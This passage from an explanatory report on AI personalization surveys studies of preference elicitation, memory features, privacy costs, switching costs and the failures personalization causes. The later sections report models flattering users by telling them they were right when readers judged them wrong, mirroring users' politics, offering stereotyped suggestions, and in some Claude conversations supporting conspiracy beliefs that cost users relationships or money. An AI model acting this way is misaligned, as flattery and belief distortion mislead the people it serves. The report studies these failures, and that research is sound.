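Using facts about the user, the method beat the system with no prior knowledge by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are inflated because that baseline did worse than chance on the two transport datasets. Facts such as age and income raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. They helped most in London, where they included whether the person owned a car and had a driving license, which limit how someone can travel regardless of their preferences. On most of the datasets, the language model's knowledge of the task helped more than what it inferred about the individual.

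Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a developer would have to survey to match the guesses. By a measure that rewards accurate probabilities, the number is roughly 6 to 40, depending on the dataset. By simple accuracy, it is about 6 at most, except for beer, where it is about 65. A company with millions of users therefore has little use for the guesses, except when it launches something new.

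The head start also fades quickly. On three of the datasets, the system with no prior knowledge caught up in accuracy after one observed choice, but on three others an advantage of 2 to 4 points persisted. The language model was also very overconfident. The researchers had to widen the plausible ranges it gave about 16-fold before the system learned well from people's choices. In the shrinkage formula, overconfidence makes k too large, so the system keeps giving too much weight to its first guess after the user has shown that it is wrong.

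These choices were between products or between journeys, each described by a few features, so the results apply most directly to an assistant that shops or books travel, and less to one that has to guess how someone likes explanations written.

### Picking between finished answers

People who can't describe what they want may still recognize it. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues present UserAlign, a method in which a system writes 20 answers to a question and shows the user two at a time. UserAlign represents each answer as a list of numbers and the user's taste as a weight on each number. Every choice rules out the weights that would have led to the opposite choice. For example, a user who picks a mild lentil soup over a spicy beef curry can't love both spice and meat, but the choice doesn't show which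 of the two they dislike. UserAlign next compares the current favorite with the answer that could still beat it by the largest margin.

Unlike CAPE, UserAlign was tested with real people. Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 participants, of whom half followed their own tastes and half played a role. The image tasks used a pool of 40 images. At the end, participants compared the chosen answer with the default one without knowing which was which. The table shows how often those following their own tastes preferred the chosen answer.

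| How the system chose | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 | Images, 10 | Images, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the comparisons | 44% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| From comparisons of random pairs | 73% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| UserAlign | 79% | 86% | 80% | 82% |

After five comparisons, people preferred the resulting answer about food to the default nearly four times out of five. Most of the gain came from having any comparisons at all, as with the random questions in the CAPE test. For images, UserAlign's advantage over random pairs was within the margin of error.

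It is unclear how much of the gain comes from personalization. Some of the 20 answers may have been better than the default for nearly everyone, and the study has no comparison with the answer that most other participants liked. The random picks lost more often than they won, so a larger pool doesn't help by itself. But a developer might get part of the improvement by sending everyone the most popular answer.

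UserAlign learns fast because it assumes that people never choose by mistake, so one careless click can rule out the user's true taste. This risk is smaller within a single session, which lasted 7.5 minutes on average, than over days or weeks. The method also starts again with each question, so the user's effort improves only one answer.

### Training a model to adapt

With more choices from each user, a developer can train a model to learn quickly from small samples, which is called meta-learning. *One Adapts to Any* builds on a method that begins training with the same starting weights for every user. For each training user, the system adjusts those weights in a few steps using some of the user's choices, then checks how well it predicts the rest. It then changes the starting weights so that the same few steps will lead to better predictions next time. The starting weights serve much the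 same purpose as the population mean in the shrinkage formula.

Dong and colleagues tested another form of meta-learning, Group Preference Optimization, on new simulated users from PersonalLLM who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. The method's accuracy approached that of separate reward models trained on about 100,000 comparisons. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user did barely better than using the pooled model. A new user can agree with someone on many choices and still differ on the next one, so the system has to keep learning from the new user's own choices.

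These simulated users never contradict themselves, and even 30 comparisons is about twice as many as Rezk and colleagues had from each new person.

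## What does it cost users to make their preferences known?

A physical therapist who wants an assistant to always answer questions about back pain with trial evidence, not general advice, has to find out that standing instructions exist, work out what kind of answer would be better, and then describe it or answer the assistant's questions about it. If the assistant learns from past chats instead, the therapist gives up some privacy and has to check what it has inferred. Castro and colleagues' model combines all this into one communication cost, but a designer can reduce one part without reducing the others, or can reduce it by increasing another.

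### Finding and using a setting

Many people don't know which settings they have. Besides the 68% of ChatGPT users who didn't know about its memory list, Wang and colleagues found that 67% of the Gemini users in their study didn't know it could personalize answers using their search history. When they learned about it, 92% said they would use it, but by the end of the study only 27% wanted to keep it on.

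People also leave visible settings alone. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had to choose one from a menu. GPT-5 then began switching to reasoning automatically for some questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the figures on his blog, took them as a sign that few people had used the menu.

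That was not a controlled experiment. GPT-5 was new and attracted a lot of attention, and someone who picked a reasoning model once a week would be counted on only one day out of seven. Some people may also have ignored the menu because they preferred fast answers. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that reasoning can take minutes and most users don't want to wait. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, free users later got a "Think" button, so they again had to ask for reasoning.

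The retirement plans that Carroll and colleagues studied are better evidence of inertia, because many employees who did not enroll at first joined later.

People do fill in some settings. In Wang and colleagues' field study, 251 of the 400 users had given ChatGPT their name, which takes a few seconds and no thought. The researchers had asked everyone to turn on personalization, so the share among ordinary users may be lower. Asking ChatGPT to remember something seems to be less common. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 80 regular users with at least 100 conversations each. A search for words such as "remember" and "save" found only 25 users who had ever triggered a memory update with an explicit request, though it could have missed requests worded differently.

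### Writing instructions or answering questions

A user who has found the right setting still has to fill it in. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether answering an AI's questions is easier than writing a description. They recruited 388 people and gave each person one subject: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

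Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's yes-or-no questions, answering its open-ended questions, or judging examples it made up. In the article task, two more groups judged real articles from a large collection. GPT-4 then predicted each person's yes-or-no answers about new cases. If it gave a 70% chance that someone would read an article and the person said yes, it scored 0.7. From this, the researchers subtracted the score GPT-4 got when it had no information about the person.

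GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the difference on the bread question could be due to chance.

The researchers asked people to rate how mentally demanding the task had been, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high). People generally found the AI-led methods no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and found answering yes-or-no questions and judging examples easier.

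These ratings are useful but limited. Each participant tried only one method, so the comparison is between small groups of people who may use the scale differently. The five-minute limit means the study can't show how long people would choose to spend. The researchers also excluded GPT-4's reply time from their measure of learning speed, but real users have to wait for those replies. And they paid participants to answer questions, whereas someone who just wants an assistant to write an email may find even an easy question annoying.

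### Why stated preferences can be unreliable

People often overestimate how well they have described what they want. Li and colleagues had participants write a paragraph about articles and rate how well it covered the important points. The average rating fell from 5.3 out of 7 before participants saw the test cases to 3.9 afterward. For the bread question, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

Some participants contradicted their own rules. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the participants' written paragraphs than with no information about the person, though the difference could be noise.

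Instructions about when to personalize have similar problems. Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write an instruction telling a chatbot when to personalize its answers. The most common theme, from 22% of people, was not to personalize answers about work, while 9% wanted personalization only for work. Many instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required."

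When the same people considered specific questions, it mattered less whether a question was about work than these rules suggest. They wanted personalization for 37% of work questions and 45% of personal ones, and the question about strengths and weaknesses in a job interview was among those they most often wanted personalized. Someone who writes "nothing related to my job" may not have thought of job interviews. The percentages are averages, so some people may have followed their own rule consistently.

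One explanation is that people don't already have a preference about everything. The therapist knows that doses matter, but may never have considered whether an explanation of nerve pain should start with an analogy. When an assistant asks, the therapist forms a preference from whatever comes to mind, perhaps the last good or bad analogy they read. The answer could change if the question were worded differently or asked again next week. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem in surveys.

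A constructed preference can still be useful. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4's questions raised points they hadn't considered, especially about email addresses and stealing bread. A good question can therefore help someone form a better-considered preference, but it could also push them toward a particular answer. To check for this, the researchers compared the final judgments of people who had answered GPT-4's questions with those of people who had written a paragraph. The share who said yes to each test case was similar in the two groups, which rules out a large push in one direction but not individual changes that cancel out.

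Recognizing a good answer is usually easier than describing one. To describe the ideal explanation of nerve pain, the therapist would have to anticipate its length, order, tone and vocabulary. A finished explanation contains these already, so the therapist only has to react to it. This may be why participants in Pădurean and colleagues' study could steer a system to an answer they liked with five comparisons.

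Comparing answers takes time. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes, and five comparisons take more than twelve. A yes-or-no question takes seconds, so an assistant could save the user time by asking about the preferences it can put into simple words and showing answers to compare only for the rest.

### What passive learning costs instead

An assistant can spare users most of this effort by learning from ordinary chats. Dash and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what it then stores. Their 80 participants used their right under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to get copies of their ChatGPT data, which they donated to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants.

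The researchers detected no request to save anything in 96% of cases. OpenAI has described this older memory system as relying mostly on strong cues such as "remember", but it seems to have usually acted without one. The 96% may be slightly too high, because a word search would miss a request such as "From now on, call me Sam." OpenAI's rules also allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without a request, unless they were sensitive.

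GPT-4o sorted the entries by what they contained:

| Type of information | Share of entries | Participants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Special categories of personal data, such as health | 7% | 54% |
| Mental states, such as desires, beliefs and emotions | 52% | 97% |

The personal data figures are rough. When two of the researchers labeled 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes the 28% as sensitive data, but personal data under the GDPR includes ordinary details such as names. The 7% is closer to what most people would call sensitive.

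Many of the entries contain information an assistant needs for personalization. Of the entries about mental states, 73% recorded a desire, which the study defines to include preferences and goals. So roughly 38% of all entries recorded something the user wanted, nearly always without the user having to state it as an instruction.

The user may still need to correct these entries. GPT-4o compared each one with what the user had said and with earlier memories. It classified 77% as stated by the user directly or in other words, 14% as following logically, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one case, a person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated that entry as weakly supported, though most people would probably make the same guess.

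GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded, so some of the entries it labeled unsupported may have been correct. It may also have accepted too many entries, since it was evaluating the output of another OpenAI product. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human annotators accepted a much smaller share of inferred facts, though a different model had extracted those.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's conversation or in earlier memories. With that much text, many words would match by chance. On average, only 47% of a memory's words appear in the message that triggered it.

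Checking ChatGPT's old list was quick for someone who knew where to find it. The 65 participants had an average of about 32 entries each, which would take less than three minutes to read at five seconds per entry. About three of those entries would have weak or no support. But ChatGPT's current summary may be incomplete.

Users can also have trouble telling whether a correction has worked. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back memories that users had deleted. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (2025) interviewed 18 users and found that many had an incomplete idea of how memory works and worried about its accuracy and their control over it. Such users may not know what to check after making a correction.

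Users can protect their privacy by changing how they ask. Dash and colleagues trained models to suggest less personal wording, such as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" in place of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis." More than 94% of the rewritten questions avoided linking the sensitive information to the user. The researchers used text similarity to check whether the questions kept their meaning, but didn't ask users whether the answers were as helpful. Rewriting questions by hand also takes effort, and it gives the assistant less information to use later.

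### How much people value their privacy

When Wang and colleagues asked people what mattered in deciding whether to use personalization, the most common advantage was better answers and the most common drawback was loss of privacy. Even so, more than half of every group they surveyed said they would let a chatbot use their chat history.

The researchers then tested how willing people were to share what ChatGPT had stored about them. Of the 400 ChatGPT users in the field study, 238 had something in their memory list. The researchers asked these users to share it and offered a randomly chosen half an extra $0.40. Of the 118 people not offered the payment, 25 (21%) shared their list, compared with 53 of the 120 (44%) who were offered it. With groups of this size, the true increase could be from about 11 to 35 percentage points.

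*Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, presents this result in the main text as an example of the privacy paradox, in which people say they are concerned about privacy but share sensitive data for very little. The later version, *Personalization Double Binds*, gives the same figures in an appendix.

The $0.40 payment is not a reliable measure of how much people value their chat memories. More than half of those offered it refused. Participants were also sharing their lists with university researchers who had promised not to publish anything that could identify them, and might have refused an advertiser or an employer. At the study's pay rate of $12 an hour, $0.40 is two minutes' wages, so for some people it may have only covered the effort of sending the list. Wang and colleagues think effort alone can't explain the difference, because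 everyone had to open the list anyway.

The lists that people did share included detailed health histories, illegal drug use, and information about friends and their children. Those friends had no say in whether ChatGPT stored this information or whether the user shared it, so the user's decision doesn't reflect the full loss of privacy.

Assistants can also use information the user never typed. Wang and colleagues found that 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant suggestions and 81% of Gemini's were local to the user, after excluding answers that named only chain restaurants. This saves people from typing their city, but in a 2013 study the researchers cite, people considered their current location more sensitive than their credit score or the medications they took.

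### When setup pays for itself

To see when a standing instruction is worth writing, suppose that it takes S minutes to set up and saves s seconds on each message it helps with. If the user sends n messages a week and the instruction helps with a share f of them, the time to break even is

weeks = 60S / (n × f × s − c)

Here c is the number of seconds per week that the user spends checking that the instruction is still right.

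The therapist's instruction from the start, "I treat back pain for a living, give me doses and trial evidence", has 13 words. At 40 words a minute, it takes about 20 seconds to type, so s = 20. Suppose the therapist would otherwise type it in one message out of five, and that finding the setting, deciding what to write and testing it takes ten minutes. These numbers are assumptions, as is the minute of checking per month in the last column.

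| Messages per week | Time saved per week | Break-even with no checking | Break-even with one minute of checking a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 seconds | 30 weeks | 98 weeks |
| 25 | 100 seconds | 6 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 100 | 400 seconds | 1.5 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

The middle row is close to average use in mid-2025. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users, or about 25 messages per user per week. The average may be higher now, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. But a few heavy users can raise an average a lot, so the typical user may be closer to the top row.

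A user who sends 25 messages a week, spends ten minutes on an instruction and then spends a minute a month checking would be about 65 minutes ahead after a year. The gain is worthwhile, but the task is easy to put off. If the instruction saved only 5 seconds per relevant message, breaking even would take about a year. Answering an assistant's questions for five minutes instead of writing the instruction would halve the time to break even, if the result were equally good.

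Memory takes almost no time to set up, so in this example it would save time from the first week if it learned the same facts. The formula doesn't include the loss of privacy, which could easily matter more than an hour a year to someone hiding a medical condition.

It also leaves out the benefit of better answers. Many people would never type the 13 words and would accept a generic reply. An instruction saves them no typing, so whether it is worth ten minutes depends on how much more useful it makes the answers.

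A clarifying question has to save the user time on the current request, unless the assistant remembers the answer. Suppose a question takes 10 seconds to answer and a wrong guess takes a minute to read and rewrite. On average, the question then saves time only if it prevents a wrong guess more than one time in six. If the assistant remembers the answer and would otherwise repeat the same wrong guess in ten requests, the threshold falls to one time in sixty.

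## When does knowing the user make answers worse?

Suppose the physical therapist who asks about back pain once told an assistant that they love fast, rhythmic music. One night the therapist asks for music to fall asleep to, and the assistant suggests dance tracks. The memory is accurate, but the default answer would have been better. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show how a personal fact can lead an assistant to a worse answer.

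An assistant that knows the user may also leave out options the user would have liked, or agree with an opinion it should have questioned. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for all three failures. Each of its 3,000 test cases combines a question with invented earlier chats and a profile of ten traits, such as age, health and preferences. Each model answered with neither the profile nor the chats, with one of them, and with both. The table gives averages across the models on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

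| Measure | No user information | Profile | Retrieved chats | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options included | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

With both kinds of information, the scores fell by 46, 42 and 62 points. Profiles lowered scores more than retrieved chats did, probably in part because the system retrieved chats only for questions it classified as needing them. Unlike the personalization tax, these losses come from adding text about the user to the prompt, without any extra training.

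The drops may overstate what happens in products. A model with no information about the user can't mention irrelevant details, so its score of 100 in the first row was guaranteed. The profiles were also complete, while a real assistant may have only a few facts about the user. An AI judge did much of the scoring. Six people who checked a sample agreed with it 84–90% of the time, but they saw its verdicts first, which may have swayed them.

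### Personal facts in the wrong place

Models differ widely in how often they bring up irrelevant facts about the user. When given a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 on avoiding such facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. When a profile makes an answer worse, it often adds clutter rather than errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested three models on standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and found that a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%.

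Feng and colleagues built the RPEval benchmark to test whether a model correctly identifies when a preference matters. Each of its 953 test items pairs a request with a preference, and the model must choose whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly.

| | Should ignore it | Should use it alongside others | Should base the answer on it |
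|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models did badly at ignoring preferences that didn't apply, even though they were instructed to check each one. When a request came with several preferences, people sorted all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so only 2–6% of the time.

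Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results only partly support this, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst when there was a single preference to ignore. In tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model was better at avoiding irrelevant details than the smallest.

One cause is that memory systems tend to retrieve something even when nothing is relevant. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to the user's history, such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS when the user mostly talks about cooking. The systems still returned memories. While writing their answers, the models put more than twice as much weight (attention), on average, on each word of memory as on each word of the question. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered the overall score by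 26–61%. The more elaborate systems, which summarize the user's character or link events together, generally did worse than simple retrieval.

A simple relevance check can remove most of this problem. When Wang, Wu and colleagues had five models consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering, the models' average score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 53 to 91.

Feng and colleagues' filter, RP-Reasoner, reasons about how people phrase requests. It lists what the user might have meant and ranks the possibilities using Bayes' rule:

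P(intention | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that intention would use these words. A person who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have asked for it, so "something to fall asleep to" is evidence against that intention. The second term is the probability of the intention given the person's known tastes.

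The researchers tested the filter on failures from a large commercial assistant and report that it fixed about 80% of them. It handled 83% of preferences correctly, and got every preference right in 73% of cases. An ordinary prompt got every preference right in 48% of the same cases, so the filter added about 25 percentage points. Adding a reminder to check relevance lowered the figure to 13%, which suggests that the wording of such a check matters a lot.

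Filters can also remove facts the assistant needs. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories. The strongest raised scores on their benchmark by up to 20%, but often lowered scores on a separate test of remembering the user, by as much as 8.5%. The gentler ones preserved the assistant's ability to remember the user but raised benchmark scores by at most 6.7%.

### Fewer options

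A relevant preference can also make an answer worse. If the therapist asks how to unwind after work, an assistant that knows they love jazz may suggest only concerts and playlists. Those are sensible suggestions, but the therapist might have liked swimming just as much.

Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how personal information affects whether models include useful suggestions in their advice. They combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the suggestions that models gave to all 50 people, about 20 in total, and labeled which ones would be useful to each person. The average answer included about 80% of the suggestions useful to that person when the model had no personal information, and about 40% when it had a profile and retrieved chats. The useful suggestions that models left out varied with the person's gender, age and physical health.

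The size of this effect is uncertain. In a separate regression on 200 person-question pairs, a profile reduced the share of useful options by only about 5.5 percentage points. A shorter list is also not always worse, since someone who wants a recommendation may prefer four good ideas to eight, and the measure does not reflect whether the assistant picked the best ones.

Narrowing can also build up over many chats. Hu and colleagues asked related but distinct questions about a user's interests and scored variety as 1 minus the average similarity between the answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72% without memory and 54–63% with it. Some of this similarity could be a consistent style that the user likes, but some could come from bringing up the same hobby in every reply. This narrowing makes each user's own answers more alike, unlike the homogenization across users that defaults cause.

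The relevance check that worked well on stray facts did little for this problem. On the same five models, it raised the share of useful options only from 35% to 43%, compared with 81% when the models had no personal information. The check screens preferences for relevance, and a love of jazz is relevant to unwinding.

A neutral mode, which answers without personal data, would avoid the narrowing but lose the benefit of knowing the user. A compromise would be to list options without the profile and then use the profile only to rank them. The 81% suggests that such a list would be fairly complete, but Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test this design.

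### Flattery and political mirroring

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy: agreement sycophancy, which is telling users they are right when they aren't, and perspective sycophancy, which is presenting the world from their point of view. The study, by researchers at MIT and Penn State, is valuable because it uses real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each.

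To test for sycophancy, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote each as a request for advice ending in a question like "Was I wrong?" and gave it to five models, with and without a student's history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority label of three people in 81.5% of a sample.

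| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with real chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Although the memory profiles were summaries of the same chats, they had a larger effect on three of the models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts in them. Filler chats containing nothing about the user also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Sycophancy did not clearly depend on how well a model understood the student's personality.

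Mirroring someone's politics does require knowing their politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's chats. The students, who didn't know which answer was which, rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own views. Having the chats made no clear difference by itself. But when a model had inferred the student's politics very accurately, the ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher than when it couldn't infer them at all. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's were for 71%.

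The researchers didn't test memory profiles for mirroring, so the profiles' large effect on flattery may not carry over. A policy that appeals to the user can be a good answer, but it becomes a problem when someone wants a neutral account and gets one side. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that when they reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. That would be fine for a choice between two restaurants but not for a question that evidence should settle.

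Some users may want an assistant that mirrors their politics. CJR quotes Sam Altman as saying that ChatGPT should start from a middle position but let users push it toward being "super woke" or conservative. As of April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalization changes the way chatbots present news.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give the most careful estimate of how much personal information increases inappropriate agreement, and it is much smaller than the others. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented person. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3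 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect. A long conversation about unrelated science lowered the rate slightly, unlike the filler chats in Jain and colleagues' study.

The relevance check helps more with sycophancy than with narrowing, but not enough. In the test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, it raised five models' average score for resisting sycophancy from 12 to 40, still well below the 81 they averaged without personal information.

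Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a request calls for correction or disagreement. Judging by their comparison, this would reduce inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, but some models would still agree inappropriately almost half the time. In Jain and colleagues' study, models with no history still told users they had done nothing wrong in 30–73% of cases.

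A stronger remedy would be for the assistant to decide what the evidence supports before it sees the profile, then use the profile only to choose the wording. The therapist could get trial results and a patient a plain explanation, but both would get the same answer about whether a treatment works. Jain and colleagues propose a related check, comparing a personalized answer with one written without context to see whether it has drifted. Several Claude models rarely agreed inappropriately whether or not they had a profile, which is some evidence that models can keep personal data from changing their conclusions. It doesn't show whether a separate check would make other models as resistant.

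### Generic answers and stereotypes

Assistants can also infer what someone wants from their race, gender or age. Suppose an option suits 60% of people in a minority group and 20% of everyone else. A default that follows the majority leaves the option out and fails 60% of the group, while an assistant that infers group membership and offers only that option fails 40%. Inferring membership serves more people in the group, but those it fails get an answer based on a stereotype.

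Wang, Beeghly and colleagues describe a double bind in which the people with the most to lose from generic answers are also the most exposed to stereotyping. In their survey, people rated both worries from 0 to 10.

| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White respondents | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

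Black respondents also wanted answers adapted to their race for 17% of questions, compared with 11% for White respondents, and women wanted answers adapted to their gender slightly more often than men did (23% compared with 20%). So a company that removed all group information to avoid stereotyping would disappoint some of the people it meant to protect.

The chatbots in the field study made both kinds of mistake. When asked for dating apps, ChatGPT suggested one aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. The researchers couldn't tell what these guesses were based on.

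Some differences could have legal consequences. Gemini suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods to men and women. There was preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighborhoods with slightly higher incomes. American law restricts targeting credit and housing ads by gender, but it is unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot's advice.

A developer could forbid the assistant to use gender in such cases and, in other cases, let it use the preferences users state. For haircuts or food, it could offer a varied list or ask a question instead of guessing. This would take users some effort, but they wouldn't have to choose between being ignored and being stereotyped. Developers would need to check the results on real accounts, because prompts that state a user's race or gender exaggerate the differences. Developers who relied on such prompts might overcorrect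 and make answers more generic.

### What people approve of now and what they would endorse later

What someone likes when they read an answer, their immediate preference, can differ from their considered interests, which are what they would want, by their own values, once they knew the facts and had time to reflect. Suppose the therapist has quarreled with a colleague and asks whether an angry reply would be fair. One answer says yes, and another points out the colleague's side. A thumbs-up for the first answer may reflect good advice if the therapist is in the right, or relief at being agreed with if not. The developer sees the same thumbs-up either way, so a reward model trained on the therapist's ratings would learn to agree in both cases.

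In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

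Nobody checked who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been right to become more confident. But the pattern was the same, and the effects on both judgments were larger, in an experiment with invented conflicts where human readers had found the user in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

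Evidence from ordinary use supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more thumbs-up than average. People choose which conversations to rate, so this doesn't prove that most users like such answers, but a developer who looked only at ratings would count them as successes.

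A few users said later in the same conversation that they had made a mistake. In about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many quickly regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me", even though the draft may have been exactly what they asked for.

People don't always reward agreement, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between AI answers. People chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap also depended on who was choosing. When the user had made an unjustified moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena favored the more validating answer by 23 points, while annotators in Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly favored the less validating one.

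Developers could therefore reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and what they ask for. Their instructions to AI judges also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told to reward values such as supportiveness, which some of the instructions defined as validating the user's views. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judges rewarded the opposite values. The researchers chose values likely to cause trouble, so a typical value would probably produce a smaller gap.

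Asking users again after a week would catch some of the messages they regretted sending, but it would work less well for false beliefs. In about 50 other conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that Claude had supported, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed what they had been told, so they would probably have rated the answers well a week later too.

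## Who pays for personalization and who captures its value?

Providers pay for the computing power and storage that personalization needs, and would pay far more if they trained an adapter for every user. Users give up time and privacy, and some also pay a subscription fee. Users get the better answers, but providers can capture part of that value because people find it harder to leave an assistant that has learned their preferences.

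### How a profile becomes a switching cost

Suppose the physical therapist has used one assistant for a year. It has learned what evidence the therapist wants about back pain, how to lay out a patient handout, and what each current project is about. A rival assistant is equally capable but has none of this information. The therapist's switching cost is what they would lose by moving, mainly the time spent teaching the new assistant and the worse answers in the meantime.

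The therapist will stay as long as

old price − new price < S/T + (value of old model − value of new model)

S is the switching cost, and T is the number of months the therapist expects to use the new assistant. The values are what each model would be worth per month if both were equally well personalized to the therapist. The table uses invented numbers, with the therapist's time worth $30 an hour and T set at 12 months.

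| | Without memory import | With memory import |
|---|---|---|
| Time to teach the new assistant | 3 hours ($90) | 30 minutes ($15) |
| Worse answers while it learns | $30 | $9 |
| Total switching cost | $120 | $24 |
| Cost per month over a year | $10 | $2 |

If the rival charges $20 a month, the current provider can charge almost $30 without losing the therapist. If both charge $20, the therapist will stay with the current provider even if its model is worth up to $10 a month less. Importing memories reduces both gaps to $2. The therapist would then switch to a rival model worth $6 more per month, but would not switch without the import.

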